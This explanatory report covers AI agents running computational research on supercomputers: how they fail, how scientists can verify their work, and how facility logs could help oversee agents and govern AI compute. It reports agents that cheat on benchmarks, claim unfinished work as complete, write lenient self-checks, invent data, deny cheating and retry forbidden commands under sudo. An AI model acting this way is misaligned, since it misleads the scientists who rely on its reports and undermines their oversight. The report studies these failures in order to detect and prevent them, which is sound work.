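*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports cheating rates from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7, averaged over ten kinds of task. Most of the tasks included a planted opportunity to cheat. One tested an agent's own ability to design a protein that binds to a given target, and an old Slurm log pointed to a colleague's designs. After a checking tool had rejected seven of its attempts, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at the colleague's work, then opened the file in its next command. Telling agents not to cheat could reduce cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it.

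Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated isn't a reliable check either. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute found that every model it examined attempted to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

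The tests behind these rates measure what agents do when a shortcut is available, not the chance that a simulation is wrong. The alloy study has no hidden answer key to find, but an agent could still make unfinished work look finished, for example by plotting an average from a failed run. An agent could also make an honest mistake and never find out, because agents get less feedback in science than in programming. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) notes that a software agent works towards a target it can verify, while an agent analysing data has no direct access to the experiments that produced the data.

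### What goes wrong in agent-run research

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Scientists, most of them from DOE laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 computational papers and set the conditions for a good result. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, running the calculations and writing a paper for each. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check.

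In 90 cases the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it hadn't. A paper could have several of these faults, and a single breach was enough to fail it. Some newer models did much better. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed on none.

In the alloy study, Claude Fable 5 planned to run four kinds of calculation at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to confirm that every run was complete, but the program checked against the list of scheduled runs instead of the original plan. It therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never been scheduled. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 of the agents' work histories and found similarly lenient self-checking in 58.

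Most of the unsupported numbers in these papers came from the agent's files but belonged to a different run, measurement or experiment. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 results without proper support, 47 of which were misattributed in this way. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of quantum operations, but in the files 1.57 was the time in seconds that one step had taken.

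Agents sometimes invent results. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes Earth-science agents that, when a download failed, generated random numbers and stored them in variables named like model output. The developers added an automatic check that stops a run when it finds this pattern in the code, and it has since caught real cases. Another rule fails any agent that retrieves data at least three times without calculating anything from them.

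Ordinary programming errors may be harder to catch. In *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), agents built on models much weaker than today's tried to reproduce 30 physics papers and never fully succeeded. They often described an equation correctly, then got a sign or a scaling factor wrong in the code. The program usually ran without error messages and produced plausible output. The agents almost never tested their code on a problem with a known answer.

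### Checks that cover every job

The easiest check for the alloy study is to compare what the agent ran with what the scientist approved. A short program can read the composition, temperature and tolerance from each job's files and compare them with the table of 65 runs. The program should start from that table, because starting from the agent's own job list could repeat the 41-of-41 mistake. This check would reveal the 800-kelvin run and the looser tolerance for alloy 12. It would also catch an agent that used the simulation's default temperature, as most did in one of Metere's tests, but it would miss a mistake in the table itself.

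Test cases with known answers can catch some errors that affect every run and that a dry run like LARA's would miss. Before starting, the agent could use the same software and settings to simulate a pure metal and compare its density with laboratory measurements. A mismatch would point to a fault in the program, its settings or its model of the forces between atoms. A match would be only partly reassuring, because the same force model may work less well for alloys.

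The scientist can also check whether a simulation conserves energy. The total energy of an isolated group of atoms should stay constant, so a steady drift suggests that the time step is too long or that the forces are wrong. The alloy runs control the temperature by adding and removing energy, so this check would need a short extra run with that control switched off. It would not detect a wrong temperature, since a simulation at 800 kelvin can conserve energy as well as one at 900.

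The scientist can then recompute all 65 points on the graph from the raw output, using a script that the agent didn't write. This takes very little computing and would catch a value from the wrong run, as long as the files are labeled with their job numbers.

Searching the files for each reported number isn't enough. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this simple test accepted 87 to 95 percent of the results that lacked proper support. They built a better checker, which works as follows:

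1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with each entry's label and file name.
3. It repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly different numbers, which act as decoys.
4. It certifies the reported number if the wording matches well enough and no decoy scores as high.

Of the 85 numbers the checker certified in the hand-labelled sample, 78 had proper support. But it certifies only about a quarter of all results, and most of the others also had support. A number that fails this check needs a closer look, but the failure isn't evidence of an error.

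### Can a second model do the checking?

A second model can read far more than a person and is better than a fixed program at understanding what a sentence refers to. In the same sample, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95 percent of the supported numbers, compared with 49 percent for the checker. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted 7. The two worked best together. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted among those the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 51 were supported.

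General verdicts from a model are less dependable. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to judge the papers, including its own. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of them with Claude Opus 5.5, 12 passed on integrity, compared with 6 under GPT-6 Astra. Each model was highly consistent when it graded the same paper again, despite their different pass counts, so consistency is weak evidence that a verdict is right. Claude Opus 5.5 also found that OpenAI's agents had the cleanest papers, which makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra's high score came only from judging itself.

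For the alloy study, it would be better to ask the reviewing model narrow questions, such as whether the point for alloy 12 at 900 kelvin comes from job 48307. It should get direct access to the files instead of the first agent's summary. The review should also be compulsory. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an agent that had only written instructions and claimed success on all eight of its tasks. None of those claims held up. The gap between claims and verified results closed only when the developers built mandatory checks into the system.

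### Why two correct runs can differ

Running a job again is the most direct check, but two correct runs may not give identical numbers. Computers store most non-whole numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

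On 64 nodes, each processor adds up its own share of the numbers, and the program then combines the partial sums. The order of addition can vary with timing or with the number of processors, which can change how the result is rounded. Scientific programs usually keep about 16 digits, so the difference starts out tiny. In a simulation of moving atoms it grows quickly, and two valid runs soon have their atoms in different places. Averages such as density should still agree closely.

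The scientist therefore needs a tolerance, a difference small enough to accept. (This is separate from the tolerance inside the simulation that the agent loosened.) Each run's average has some statistical uncertainty, which the scientist can estimate by dividing the run into long blocks and comparing their averages. If that uncertainty, measured as a standard error, is *s* for each of two independent runs, then about 95 percent of valid reruns should agree within

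1.96 × √2 × *s* ≈ 2.8*s*

If an agent reports a density of 7.900 grams per cubic centimetre with a standard error of 0.002, a rerun should normally fall within about 0.006 of that result. About one rerun in 20 will fall outside that range even if everything is correct, so after a single miss the scientist should run the calculation again before blaming the agent. The scientist should also set the tolerance before seeing the rerun, to avoid the temptation to widen it until the results agree.

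It also matters which quantity the scientist compares. In one of Qiu and colleagues' tasks, an agent simplified a model of atomic nuclei. It got the sizes of the nuclei reasonably right, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 megaelectronvolts, when the tolerance was 0.5. A scientist who checked only the sizes would have accepted the model.

Liu and colleagues required a bit-for-bit match from their geophysics program. This is an excellent test where it works, but it would probably reject correct reruns in the alloy study.

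### Which of the 65 jobs to rerun

After the failed first attempt at alloy 12, the project has about 37 node-hours left, far too few for a full rerun. The scientist must therefore request more time or, better, set some aside before the study starts. If the 65 jobs cover 13 alloys at five temperatures each, leaving out one alloy would free 3,840 node-hours, exactly enough for these four reruns:

| Point to rerun | Why | What to change | Node-hours |
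|---|---|---|---|
| Alloy 12 at 900 kelvin | The agent loosened the tolerance without approval | Restore the original tolerance and halve the time step | 1,536 |
| The alloy the paper recommends, at the temperature where it performs worst | The main conclusion depends on it | Use new random starting velocities | 768 |
| The point furthest from the trend of its neighbours | It may be an error or a discovery | Use new random starting velocities | 768 |
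| One point chosen at random | It might reveal a problem nobody suspected | Use new random starting velocities | 768 |

The rerun of alloy 12 takes twice as long because halving the time step doubles the number of steps. It needs about 24 hours, which is within Perlmutter's limit. If the calculation still doesn't converge, the scientist could rerun a neighbouring alloy with the looser tolerance and see how much its result changes.

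Only one of the reruns is random because finding errors through random reruns takes a lot of computing time. If ten of the 65 jobs had a wrong setting, one random rerun would have a 15 percent chance of including any of them, and three would have a 40 percent chance. Comparing the jobs with the approved table covers all 65 and takes almost no computing time.

A colleague should prepare the new input files from the approved table rather than copy the agent's. Rerunning the 800-kelvin job with copied files would produce the same wrong answer, and the agreement would look like confirmation.

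If there is time for only one standard job, it is best to run it for the recommended alloy. The scientist could then mark alloy 12's point on the graph as less certain, or leave it out and explain why.

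## What do facility logs record, and what can be inferred from them?

A colleague who checks the alloy study works mostly with files that the agent made or could have changed. The facility keeps its own records of the same jobs, which staff use to charge projects, find faulty hardware and investigate break-ins. An agent with an ordinary user's permissions can't edit most of these records. The facility's records contain much more evidence about what ran on the machine than about who or what decided to run it.

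### Seven kinds of log

Centres differ in what they collect, but these are the usual sources:

| Source | What it records | How often | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins | Account, time, network address, login method | At each login | Staff |
| Commands and processes | Programs started on a login node, sometimes with their full command lines | At each start, or in samples | Staff |
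| Scheduler accounting | User, project, size, times and outcome | For each job and each program launched within it | Staff, and users for their own jobs |
| Hardware telemetry | Processor and GPU use, memory, power, temperature | Often once a second | Staff |
| File input and output | How much a program read and wrote | When the program ends | Staff, and users for their own programs |
| Network connections | The addresses at both ends, the time, the amount of data | At each connection | Security staff |
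| Facility interfaces | The token, the request and the response | At each request | Staff |

Scheduler accounting is the most complete record of jobs, because ordinary batch jobs can reach the compute nodes only through the scheduler. *An LLM-enabled Workflow for Understanding and Evolving HPC Scheduling Practices* (Borch, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) analysed Slurm's records of more than 1.5 million jobs on Frontier. Those jobs contained about 18 million job steps (separate program launches), or roughly 12 per job. NERSC users can look up their own jobs on a web page, which shows the last month by default.

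A login record would look the same whether the scientist or an agent on the scientist's laptop issued the commands that followed. The commands are harder to record well. The shell keeps a history file, but the user can edit it, and Bash, the most common shell, by default saves only commands entered at an interactive prompt. An agent's harness usually runs commands without such a prompt, so they may never appear in the file.

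The operating system can log each program as it starts, which is more reliable but takes computing capacity away from research. *3rd High-Performance Computing Security Workshop* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants described this overhead as a common problem. A harness can also keep the log, as USC's does, but it does not record agents that users install themselves.

Sandia National Laboratories and its partners developed the Lightweight Distributed Metric Service (LDMS) to monitor hardware. It records measures such as processor use, power, network congestion and file traffic across a whole machine at the same moment. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) reported that taking one reading a second had no significant effect on users' programs.

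Facilities can collect a great deal of data. On Summit, Frontier's predecessor at Oak Ridge, staff collected more than 100 readings every second from each of 4,626 nodes throughout 2020, according to *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026). Shin, Oles and colleagues used these readings to study power consumption across the whole machine. NERSC's monitoring system, Omni, takes in millions of measurements and log entries a second. Its sources include groundwater cooling and particle counts from California wildfires (Romanus and Lalli, *Operating End-to-End HPC Data Center Observability at Scale*, 2026). Another tool, XDMoD, helps staff analyse how people use a machine. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) applied it to NSF-funded supercomputers.

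Hardware readings come from a node and don't include a user's name. To find out whose job caused a jump in power use, staff match the node and time to the scheduler's records. This was simple on Summit, where each node ran only one job at a time, but is harder on clusters where several users' jobs share a node.

Many centres record file access with a tool called Darshan. It counts accesses separately in each process of a program, then combines the counts into one compressed log when the program ends (Argonne National Laboratory, 2023). According to Darshan's documentation, the log's file name includes the user, program, job number and date, so staff can easily match it to a scheduler record. For one of the alloy jobs, the Darshan log could show how much data the simulation read and wrote, but not that the input file had the wrong temperature.

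Darshan can miss some of an agent's work. On Perlmutter it starts automatically with programs that use MPI, but NERSC tells users to load it before compiling, and other programs need extra steps. A short Python script that an agent writes to average some results may therefore leave no Darshan log. A simulation that Slurm kills at its time limit may also leave none, because Darshan normally writes its log as the program shuts down. Newer versions can send a record of each file operation to LDMS as it happens, according to Darshan's documentation. OVIS-HPC's *Streams-enabled Application Data Collectors* explains that these records can include the user's ID and the program's full path.

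A record of every file an agent opened would be useful, but logging every read slows down large parallel file systems. Guo and colleagues report one solution, which is to monitor directories instead. Directory monitoring could show that the materials scientist's account had opened the battery project's directory, but not which files it had read there.

Participants in the same workshop rated network monitoring and gathering logs in one place among the most effective security measures for supercomputers. A connection log normally shows where data went and how much was sent, but encryption hides the contents. Interface logs, such as those of Oak Ridge's S3M, can reveal more about agents because each request has a defined meaning and comes with a token.

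How long a centre keeps a log determines which questions staff can still answer later. Slurm keeps job records indefinitely unless staff set a limit, but telemetry takes up far more space. Summit's power readings for 2021 filled 268 billion rows. In *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, Karimi, Sattar and colleagues reduced them to 201 million by averaging over ten seconds and across each job's nodes. A centre that kept only those averages could still see a job's overall power use, but not how a single node's power use changed from one second to the next.

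### The accounting record for one job

Suppose Slurm has this record of job 48307, the successful second attempt at alloy 12:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job number | 48307 |
| Job name | `alloy12_900K_v2` |
| User | `matsci01` |
| Project | `alloys` |
| Service class | regular |
| Submitted | Saturday 14 November 2026, 02:13:07 |
| Started | 05:40:12 |
| Ended | 17:38:42 |
| Nodes | 64 |
| State | COMPLETED |
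| Exit code | 0 |

The record establishes five things:

- **User:** the job ran under the scientist's account.
- **Project:** the alloy project paid for it.
- **Size:** it had 64 nodes.
- **Time:** it waited almost three and a half hours and ran for 11 hours, 58 minutes and 30 seconds, which comes to 64 × 11.975 = 766.4 node-hours.
- **Outcome:** the batch script finished without an error code.

The job record doesn't establish whether a person or an agent chose the job. Submission at two in the morning may suggest an agent, but some scientists work at that hour, and an ordinary script can submit a job at any time. Suppose the record of job 48211, the failed first attempt, ends at 02:04, and the next attempt was submitted within nine minutes. That speed makes an agent or a script more likely, but a scientist waiting for the result could have done the same.

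Slurm also doesn't record why the agent submitted the job, or that the agent loosened the tolerance, because that setting is in the simulation's input file. The job's name isn't good evidence of the temperature, since the agent chose the text. A job named `alloy12_900K_v2` could have simulated 800 kelvin, or a different alloy.

A copy of the batch script would help, and Slurm can store one if staff enable this. *Classification of HPC Job Power Consumption Using a Rich Feature Set* extracts details such as the main software and loaded modules from job scripts to predict whether a job will need a lot of power. For job 48307, the script would probably show the simulation program and the input file's name.

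Scientists may notice problems that staff can't. One operator at the 2023 workshop described users as a "human intrusion detection system" because they know their own work and often spot problems first. This works less well when an agent submits the jobs, since a scientist who sees an unfamiliar job in the list may assume that the agent had a good reason for it.

### Recognising a program from its measurements

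A job's name and script show what the submitter claimed to be running. Hardware readings can help test that claim, because different programs use processors, memory and power differently.

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a public data set for testing whether a classifier can identify the kind of neural network a job is training from GPU readings. It contains 3,430 jobs from a cluster at MIT, each training one of 26 kinds of network. The classifier is given one minute of readings from each GPU, taken about nine times a second and covering seven quantities, including utilisation, memory, temperature and power.

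One of the simplest methods did best. For each minute, it calculated how much each of the seven quantities varied and how each pair varied together, which gives 28 numbers. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, then identified the network from these numbers. It was right 93 percent of the time when the minute came from the middle of the job. On the first minute, the best method was right only 83 percent of the time, probably because loading data looks much the same whichever network comes next.

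These are good results, since the most common network accounted for only about 7 percent of the jobs. But every job in the data set was AI training, and the classifier had no "unknown" option, so it would have labelled readings from an alloy simulation as one of the 26 networks.

The test may also have been easier than it looks. The data contained more than 17,000 sets of readings, but a job that ran on several GPUs produced several sets. If sets from the same job ended up in both the training and test data, the classifier would do worse on entirely new jobs than it did in the test.

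Karimi and colleagues built a classifier for Summit that can recognise unfamiliar jobs. They had no list of which program each job ran, so they grouped jobs by how their power use changed over time. They described each job with 186 numbers, such as its average power and how often its power rose or fell sharply. A neural network reduced these to ten numbers, and a clustering program grouped similar jobs. They kept 119 groups that looked uniform.

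The system puts each new job in the nearest group, or marks it as unknown if it is too far from all of them. Every three or four months, the system looks for new groups among the unknown jobs, and a person decides whether to add them.

The classifier put 93 percent of jobs in the right group when it had 17 groups to choose from, and 86 percent when it had all 119. After training on nine months of data, it correctly sorted 87 percent of the next week's jobs but only 49 percent of those from the next three months. It was 82 to 91 percent accurate at recognising when a future job belonged to no known group.

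These accuracy figures may not hold in everyday monitoring. They cover only the roughly 60,000 jobs that ended up in the 119 groups, out of about 200,000 that the researchers tried to cluster. The groups are also patterns of power use, which different programs can share. Most machine-learning jobs and most aerodynamics jobs fell into the same broad category, heavy computing at high power, so knowing a job's category wouldn't tell staff whether it was training an AI model.

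Cryptocurrency mining should be easier to recognise because it repeats the same calculation. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) looked for its signature in a processor's hardware performance counters (the "HPC" of the title), which count low-level events such as completed instructions. They targeted the core mining algorithms, so the method isn't tied to one currency, and renaming the program presumably wouldn't defeat it.

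*Catch Me If You Can* (2020) tried to identify programs with even less equipment, a single power sensor for a whole rack of nodes. According to *Recognizing HPC Workloads*, that research aimed to detect abuse of large computing systems. One sensor per rack is cheap, but staff would still need the scheduler's records to identify the job responsible.

Ordinary logs may be enough to catch a careless cryptocurrency miner. *Crypto-Hotwire* (2021) describes how a university looked for traffic to known mining servers, then searched for mining software in files, scheduled tasks and command histories. Partner institutions noticed some of the traffic first and warned the university. *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (2024) and *SIREN* (2025), both about identifying software on supercomputers, cite a 2018 case of insider mining, in which Russian nuclear engineers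 were caught using their laboratory's supercomputer.

### Recognising AI training

In May 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* still listed reliably distinguishing AI workloads from others as an open research problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, have since achieved good results with an external probe on the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU.

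The dataset has 930 five-second recordings, each taken at ten million readings a second. They cover 17 open-weight language models, each during training and inference (running a finished model), and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. The classifier first separated AI work from other workloads, then training from inference. It was right 97 percent of the time, even though the test used language models that were not in its training data.

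The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power during the optimizer's update, which doesn't happen in inference. Each training step runs some data through the model, calculates how the model's parameters should change and then updates them. The speed of the update depends mostly on the GPU's memory, so the processor does less work and uses less power.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which concludes that power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or molecular dynamics. That conclusion is about the sustained high power use of large training runs, which many scientific programs share, while Gargiulo and Kulp looked at changes lasting much less than a thousandth of a second.

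The difference matters for supercomputers because facilities usually record power far too slowly to capture such changes. Gargiulo and Kulp found that they could discard all but one in 256 readings with little loss of accuracy, but this still left about 39,000 readings a second, while LDMS typically takes one a second.

Slower readings may be enough if they cover more than power. Gargiulo and Kulp cite another 2026 study that reliably detected language-model training from a GPU's own sensors at one reading a second, provided the operator wasn't trying to hide it. Such sensors also report temperature, clock speed and data transfers. Many supercomputer centres could collect similar readings without installing new probes.

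A busy scientific machine would be a harder test than one GPU running the same workload in a loop. A job on 64 nodes spends some of its time exchanging data and saving files. Many scientific programs also mix AI with conventional calculation. A molecular simulation that uses the neural network MACE, for example, doesn't fit neatly into "training", "inference" or "non-AI".

Scheduler records are a weaker clue to whether a job involves AI. *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* found that machine-learning jobs on one national system typically ran longer and failed more often than other jobs. These differences are averages, and many long, failed jobs have nothing to do with AI.

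Even a perfect classifier of this kind wouldn't identify agents. Job 48307 is an alloy simulation whether the scientist or an agent submitted it, and the agent's language model usually runs on a company's computers elsewhere. A classifier could still show that a job charged to the alloy project was mining cryptocurrency or training a language model.

### Can staff recognise an agent by its behaviour?

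Staff need evidence from the commands around the job to identify an agent. The Harvard measurements suggest several possible signs, and pace is the most obvious. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the median agent issued commands about 21 times as fast as the median person.

The comparison of pace covers only agents that had already been identified from the harnesses that started their commands, so it doesn't test whether pace alone would identify other agents. An ordinary shell script can issue commands much faster than either a person or an agent.

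Even a fairly accurate rule would wrongly flag many people. Suppose a rule based on pace flags 90 percent of people who run agents and 10 percent of those who don't. On a cluster with 1,000 users, 200 of whom run agents (close to the proportion at Harvard), it would flag 180 agent users and 80 others. About three in ten of the people flagged would not be running an agent.

The order of commands is probably more informative than their speed. An agent that runs `sacct`, reads the end of a log, edits an input file and calls `sbatch`, all within a minute, behaves unlike most people and unlike a simple script, which would do the same things in the same order every time. At Harvard, agents also searched directories far more than people did and sometimes retried a forbidden command under `sudo`. Staff would need a detailed command log to use these signs, with the drawbacks and gaps described above.

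Staff would have much less evidence from scheduler records alone. The typical agent at Harvard resubmitted a job in about half the time the typical person took, but many people must have been faster than that agent, so a quick resubmission is very weak evidence that an agent submitted a particular job.

Any such rule would also need regular updating. Karimi and colleagues' classifier got much worse over three months, even though scientific programs change fairly slowly. Agents' behavior could change whenever a company releases a new model or harness.

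Connections to model providers are another possible sign. An agent on a login node has to contact its model at every step, so a network log might show hundreds of short exchanges with Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers. As with traffic to mining servers, staff could look for these exchanges without reading their content.

Network traffic to an outside company's language model doesn't prove that an agent is acting on the machine. The user may be asking a chatbot for advice, or running a program that uses a language model to classify research papers. If many people share a login node, the network log may show only the node, and staff would need process records to find the user. An agent that uses a model hosted by the laboratory wouldn't contact an outside company, but the laboratory could check the model service's logs.

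When an agent runs on a laptop, the supercomputer's logs don't show its traffic with the model provider, because the laptop exchanges those messages and the supercomputer receives only an SSH connection.

Staff could get stronger evidence by combining network logs with command logs. If a user's process repeatedly receives data from a model provider and starts a command a moment later, an agent is a much better explanation than a person using a chatbot. Looking for the harness's name in the list of running programs is easier, and it works well as long as the agent runs on the cluster and nobody has renamed the program.

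### Labels for agent jobs

Having the harness label the jobs its agent submits would be simpler. Slurm already has a suitable field, the workload characterisation key, which staff can turn on. A harness could set the variable `SBATCH_WCKEY` to `agent` in every shell it opens. Slurm would then attach that label to jobs submitted from those shells, without the agent having to add it.

A second label with the harness's session number would be even more useful. A reviewer who found it on job 48307 could go straight to that session in the agent's log and read why the agent had loosened the tolerance. Without it, the reviewer would have to search the logs for a submission at 02:13.

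Labels work only if the user runs a harness that adds them and the agent doesn't remove or replace them. A harness on a laptop needs extra configuration, because SSH doesn't normally carry such environment variables to the remote machine. A facility could instead use its instruction file to tell agents to add the label themselves, but an agent might not follow the instruction.

A job labeled `agent` probably came from an agent, since people have little reason to add the label by hand. A missing label is weaker evidence, because either a person or an agent could have submitted the job.

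Users also need a reason to keep the labels. If a centre gave labelled jobs lower priority, users would soon learn to remove the label. Staff could instead offer a benefit, such as holding a labelled job for review after three identical failures, which would keep a faulty loop from using up the user's allocation.

Staff can estimate how many users label their agents' jobs by comparing the labels with samples of running programs. If they find agent harnesses running under 200 accounts in a month and only 120 of those accounts have labelled jobs, they should check the other 80, because some of those users may have submitted no jobs or submitted them all by hand. The comparison would still miss agents that run on users' laptops.

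Oak Ridge's project tokens depend less on the agent's cooperation, because the project's automation account is in effect a label that the agent can't remove. An agent with command-line access can still avoid this label by submitting jobs under the scientist's own account.

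## Could facility logs serve as an oversight layer for advanced AI?

The logs that facilities already collect might also help people keep AI systems under control. They would then serve as an oversight layer, a source of information that doesn't depend on an AI system or its user and that lets somebody notice a problem and act on it. People could use the logs to supervise agents that work on a facility, such as the materials scientist's, or to detect that somebody is training an advanced AI model there or running one on a large scale. These two uses need to be assessed separately because an agent can do serious damage with almost no computing, while training an advanced model takes a great deal.

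### Supervising the agents on a facility

For supervising agents, the facility's records are independent enough, since an agent with an ordinary account can't edit most of them. It is less clear that anyone would read them in time:

| What goes wrong | Which record would show it | Could staff act in time? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent resubmits a faulty job, one at a time | Scheduler accounting | Yes, because a weekend of this uses only about 8 percent of the allocation |
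| A rejected alloy job reappears on the battery project | Scheduler log and accounting | Probably, if a program looks for it |
| The agent deletes a colleague's results | Command log, if there is one | No |
| The agent sends unpublished data to an outside company | Network log, which shows the amount but not the contents | No |
| The agent simulates the wrong temperature | None | No |

A simple program could handle the battery case. It would look for an account that submits nearly the same job to a different project within minutes of a rejection, hold that job in the queue and email both principal investigators. A scientist who had switched projects on purpose would lose a few hours. The rule works the same way whether a person or an agent submitted the job, which is a good reason to look for harmful patterns of use instead of trying to recognise agents, which is difficult.

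When damage is immediate, logs mostly help afterwards. Staff can use them to find out which account deleted files, what else it did around that time and whom to warn.

Using logs this way seems clearly worthwhile, because the facility already has most of the records and the authority to use them, and a false alarm causes little trouble. But the logs can't replace a sandbox, which prevents the deletion in the first place.

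### Governing AI through computing

The idea of detecting advanced AI from computing records comes from research on how governments could regulate AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) starts from the three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms almost without limit, but chips are physical objects. A government can detect a large cluster, keep someone from using it and measure how much computing it provides. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a government could also track where those chips go.

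Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, apply this to companies that rent out computing. They compare these companies to banks, which have to verify customers' identities, keep records and help stop illicit payments. For customers who want enough hardware to train an advanced model, the process would work roughly like this:

1. The provider lists the types and sizes of cluster that could train such a model.
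2. It collects readings from known workloads on those clusters and uses them to build a classifier.
3. It verifies the customer's identity and asks what the customer plans to run.
4. Once the work starts, it compares the readings with the customer's answer and investigates any mismatch.

Providers already hold much of the data. In six interviews, Heim and colleagues learned that commercial providers often record how customers use processors and networks to improve their services. Billing records are especially useful because they are hard for customers to falsify. Even if the classifier fails, the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use sets an upper limit on the size of any training run.

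Heim and colleagues took a 2023 US executive order as their model. It required developers to tell the government about training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any run had used at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its threshold is still a convenient reference point.

For a public supercomputer's logs to reveal dangerous AI in the same way, four things have to be true:

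1. Developing or running such AI takes a lot of computing.
2. It happens on machines whose logs the facility keeps.
3. The logs distinguish it from ordinary science.
4. Somebody with the authority to stop it finds out in time.

### How much computing does it take?

Frontier shows what 10²⁶ operations would mean in practice. In theory, each of its nodes can perform about 1.53 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI training uses. Programs never reach the theoretical speed, and Sastry and colleagues assume 30 percent of it in a similar estimate. At that rate, the run would need

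10²⁶ ÷ (1.53 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 3,600) ≈ 60 million node-hours

This is about 70 percent of all the computing Frontier could provide in a year, and 30 times the largest request that the ALCC programme will review for that machine. A run of this size could not go unnoticed on Frontier, even without a classifier.

However, the amount of computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Over three years, even the slowest rate would reduce a requirement of 60 million node-hours to about 2.2 million, which is close to what a single ALCC project can request. The fastest rate would reduce it to fewer than 300. That is hard to believe, but the estimates vary too widely for a fixed threshold to be reliable.

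Sastry and colleagues accept that algorithms improve, but argue that the most capable models will still need the most computing, as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. A few big developers would then remain easy to find. This argument responds well to worries about what the next generation of models can do, but poorly to worries about a fixed ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, because more people can afford a model with that ability every year.

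Some dangerous models may not need much computing. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. The 2023 order set a separate, lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such models might help people design biological weapons. If the materials scientist's 50,000 node-hours were on Perlmutter's GPU nodes, they would provide about 7 × 10²² operations, on the same assumption about speed. A project of ordinary size could therefore come close to that threshold.

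Changing a finished model can take very little computing. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with a single GPU and $200. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a developer can also get more out of an existing model by using more computing each time it runs, which a limit on training wouldn't cover. A limit on running models would have to keep falling too, since more efficient models need less computing for the same result.

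Computing records are therefore most useful for finding the largest general-purpose models. To find small, specialised ones, a facility would have to know what its users are working on.

### Where the computing is

Most of the largest training runs happen outside public supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell below 20 percent. The data set covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but there is little doubt that companies' share grew.

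The research group Epoch AI measures AI computing in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers used at the end of 2025. Livermore's El Capitan, the fastest American supercomputer, has more than 44,000 AMD processors, according to ScienceBlog's *El Capitan Supercomputer Dominates Three Global Rankings*. Each processor's rated speed at AI arithmetic is about the same as an H100's.

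| Computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| El Capitan | About 44,000 |
| Largest single AI data centre in late May 2026 (Meta's Prometheus) | About 760,000 |
| Everything Anthropic used in December 2025 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Everything OpenAI used in December 2025 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |

Prometheus alone had about 17 times El Capitan's capacity. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the gap has probably grown since May.

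Supercomputer rankings can be misleading about this because they measure the high-precision arithmetic that simulations need. The world's top-ranked machine, in Shenzhen, has no GPUs or other accelerators. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993. Much of the new hardware is going to AI data centres instead.

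These figures make a much stronger case for watching cloud companies than for watching national laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI calculated that five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. But two of those five, Google and Meta, also train their own models. Their records are much less independent because the record keeper and the customer are the same company.

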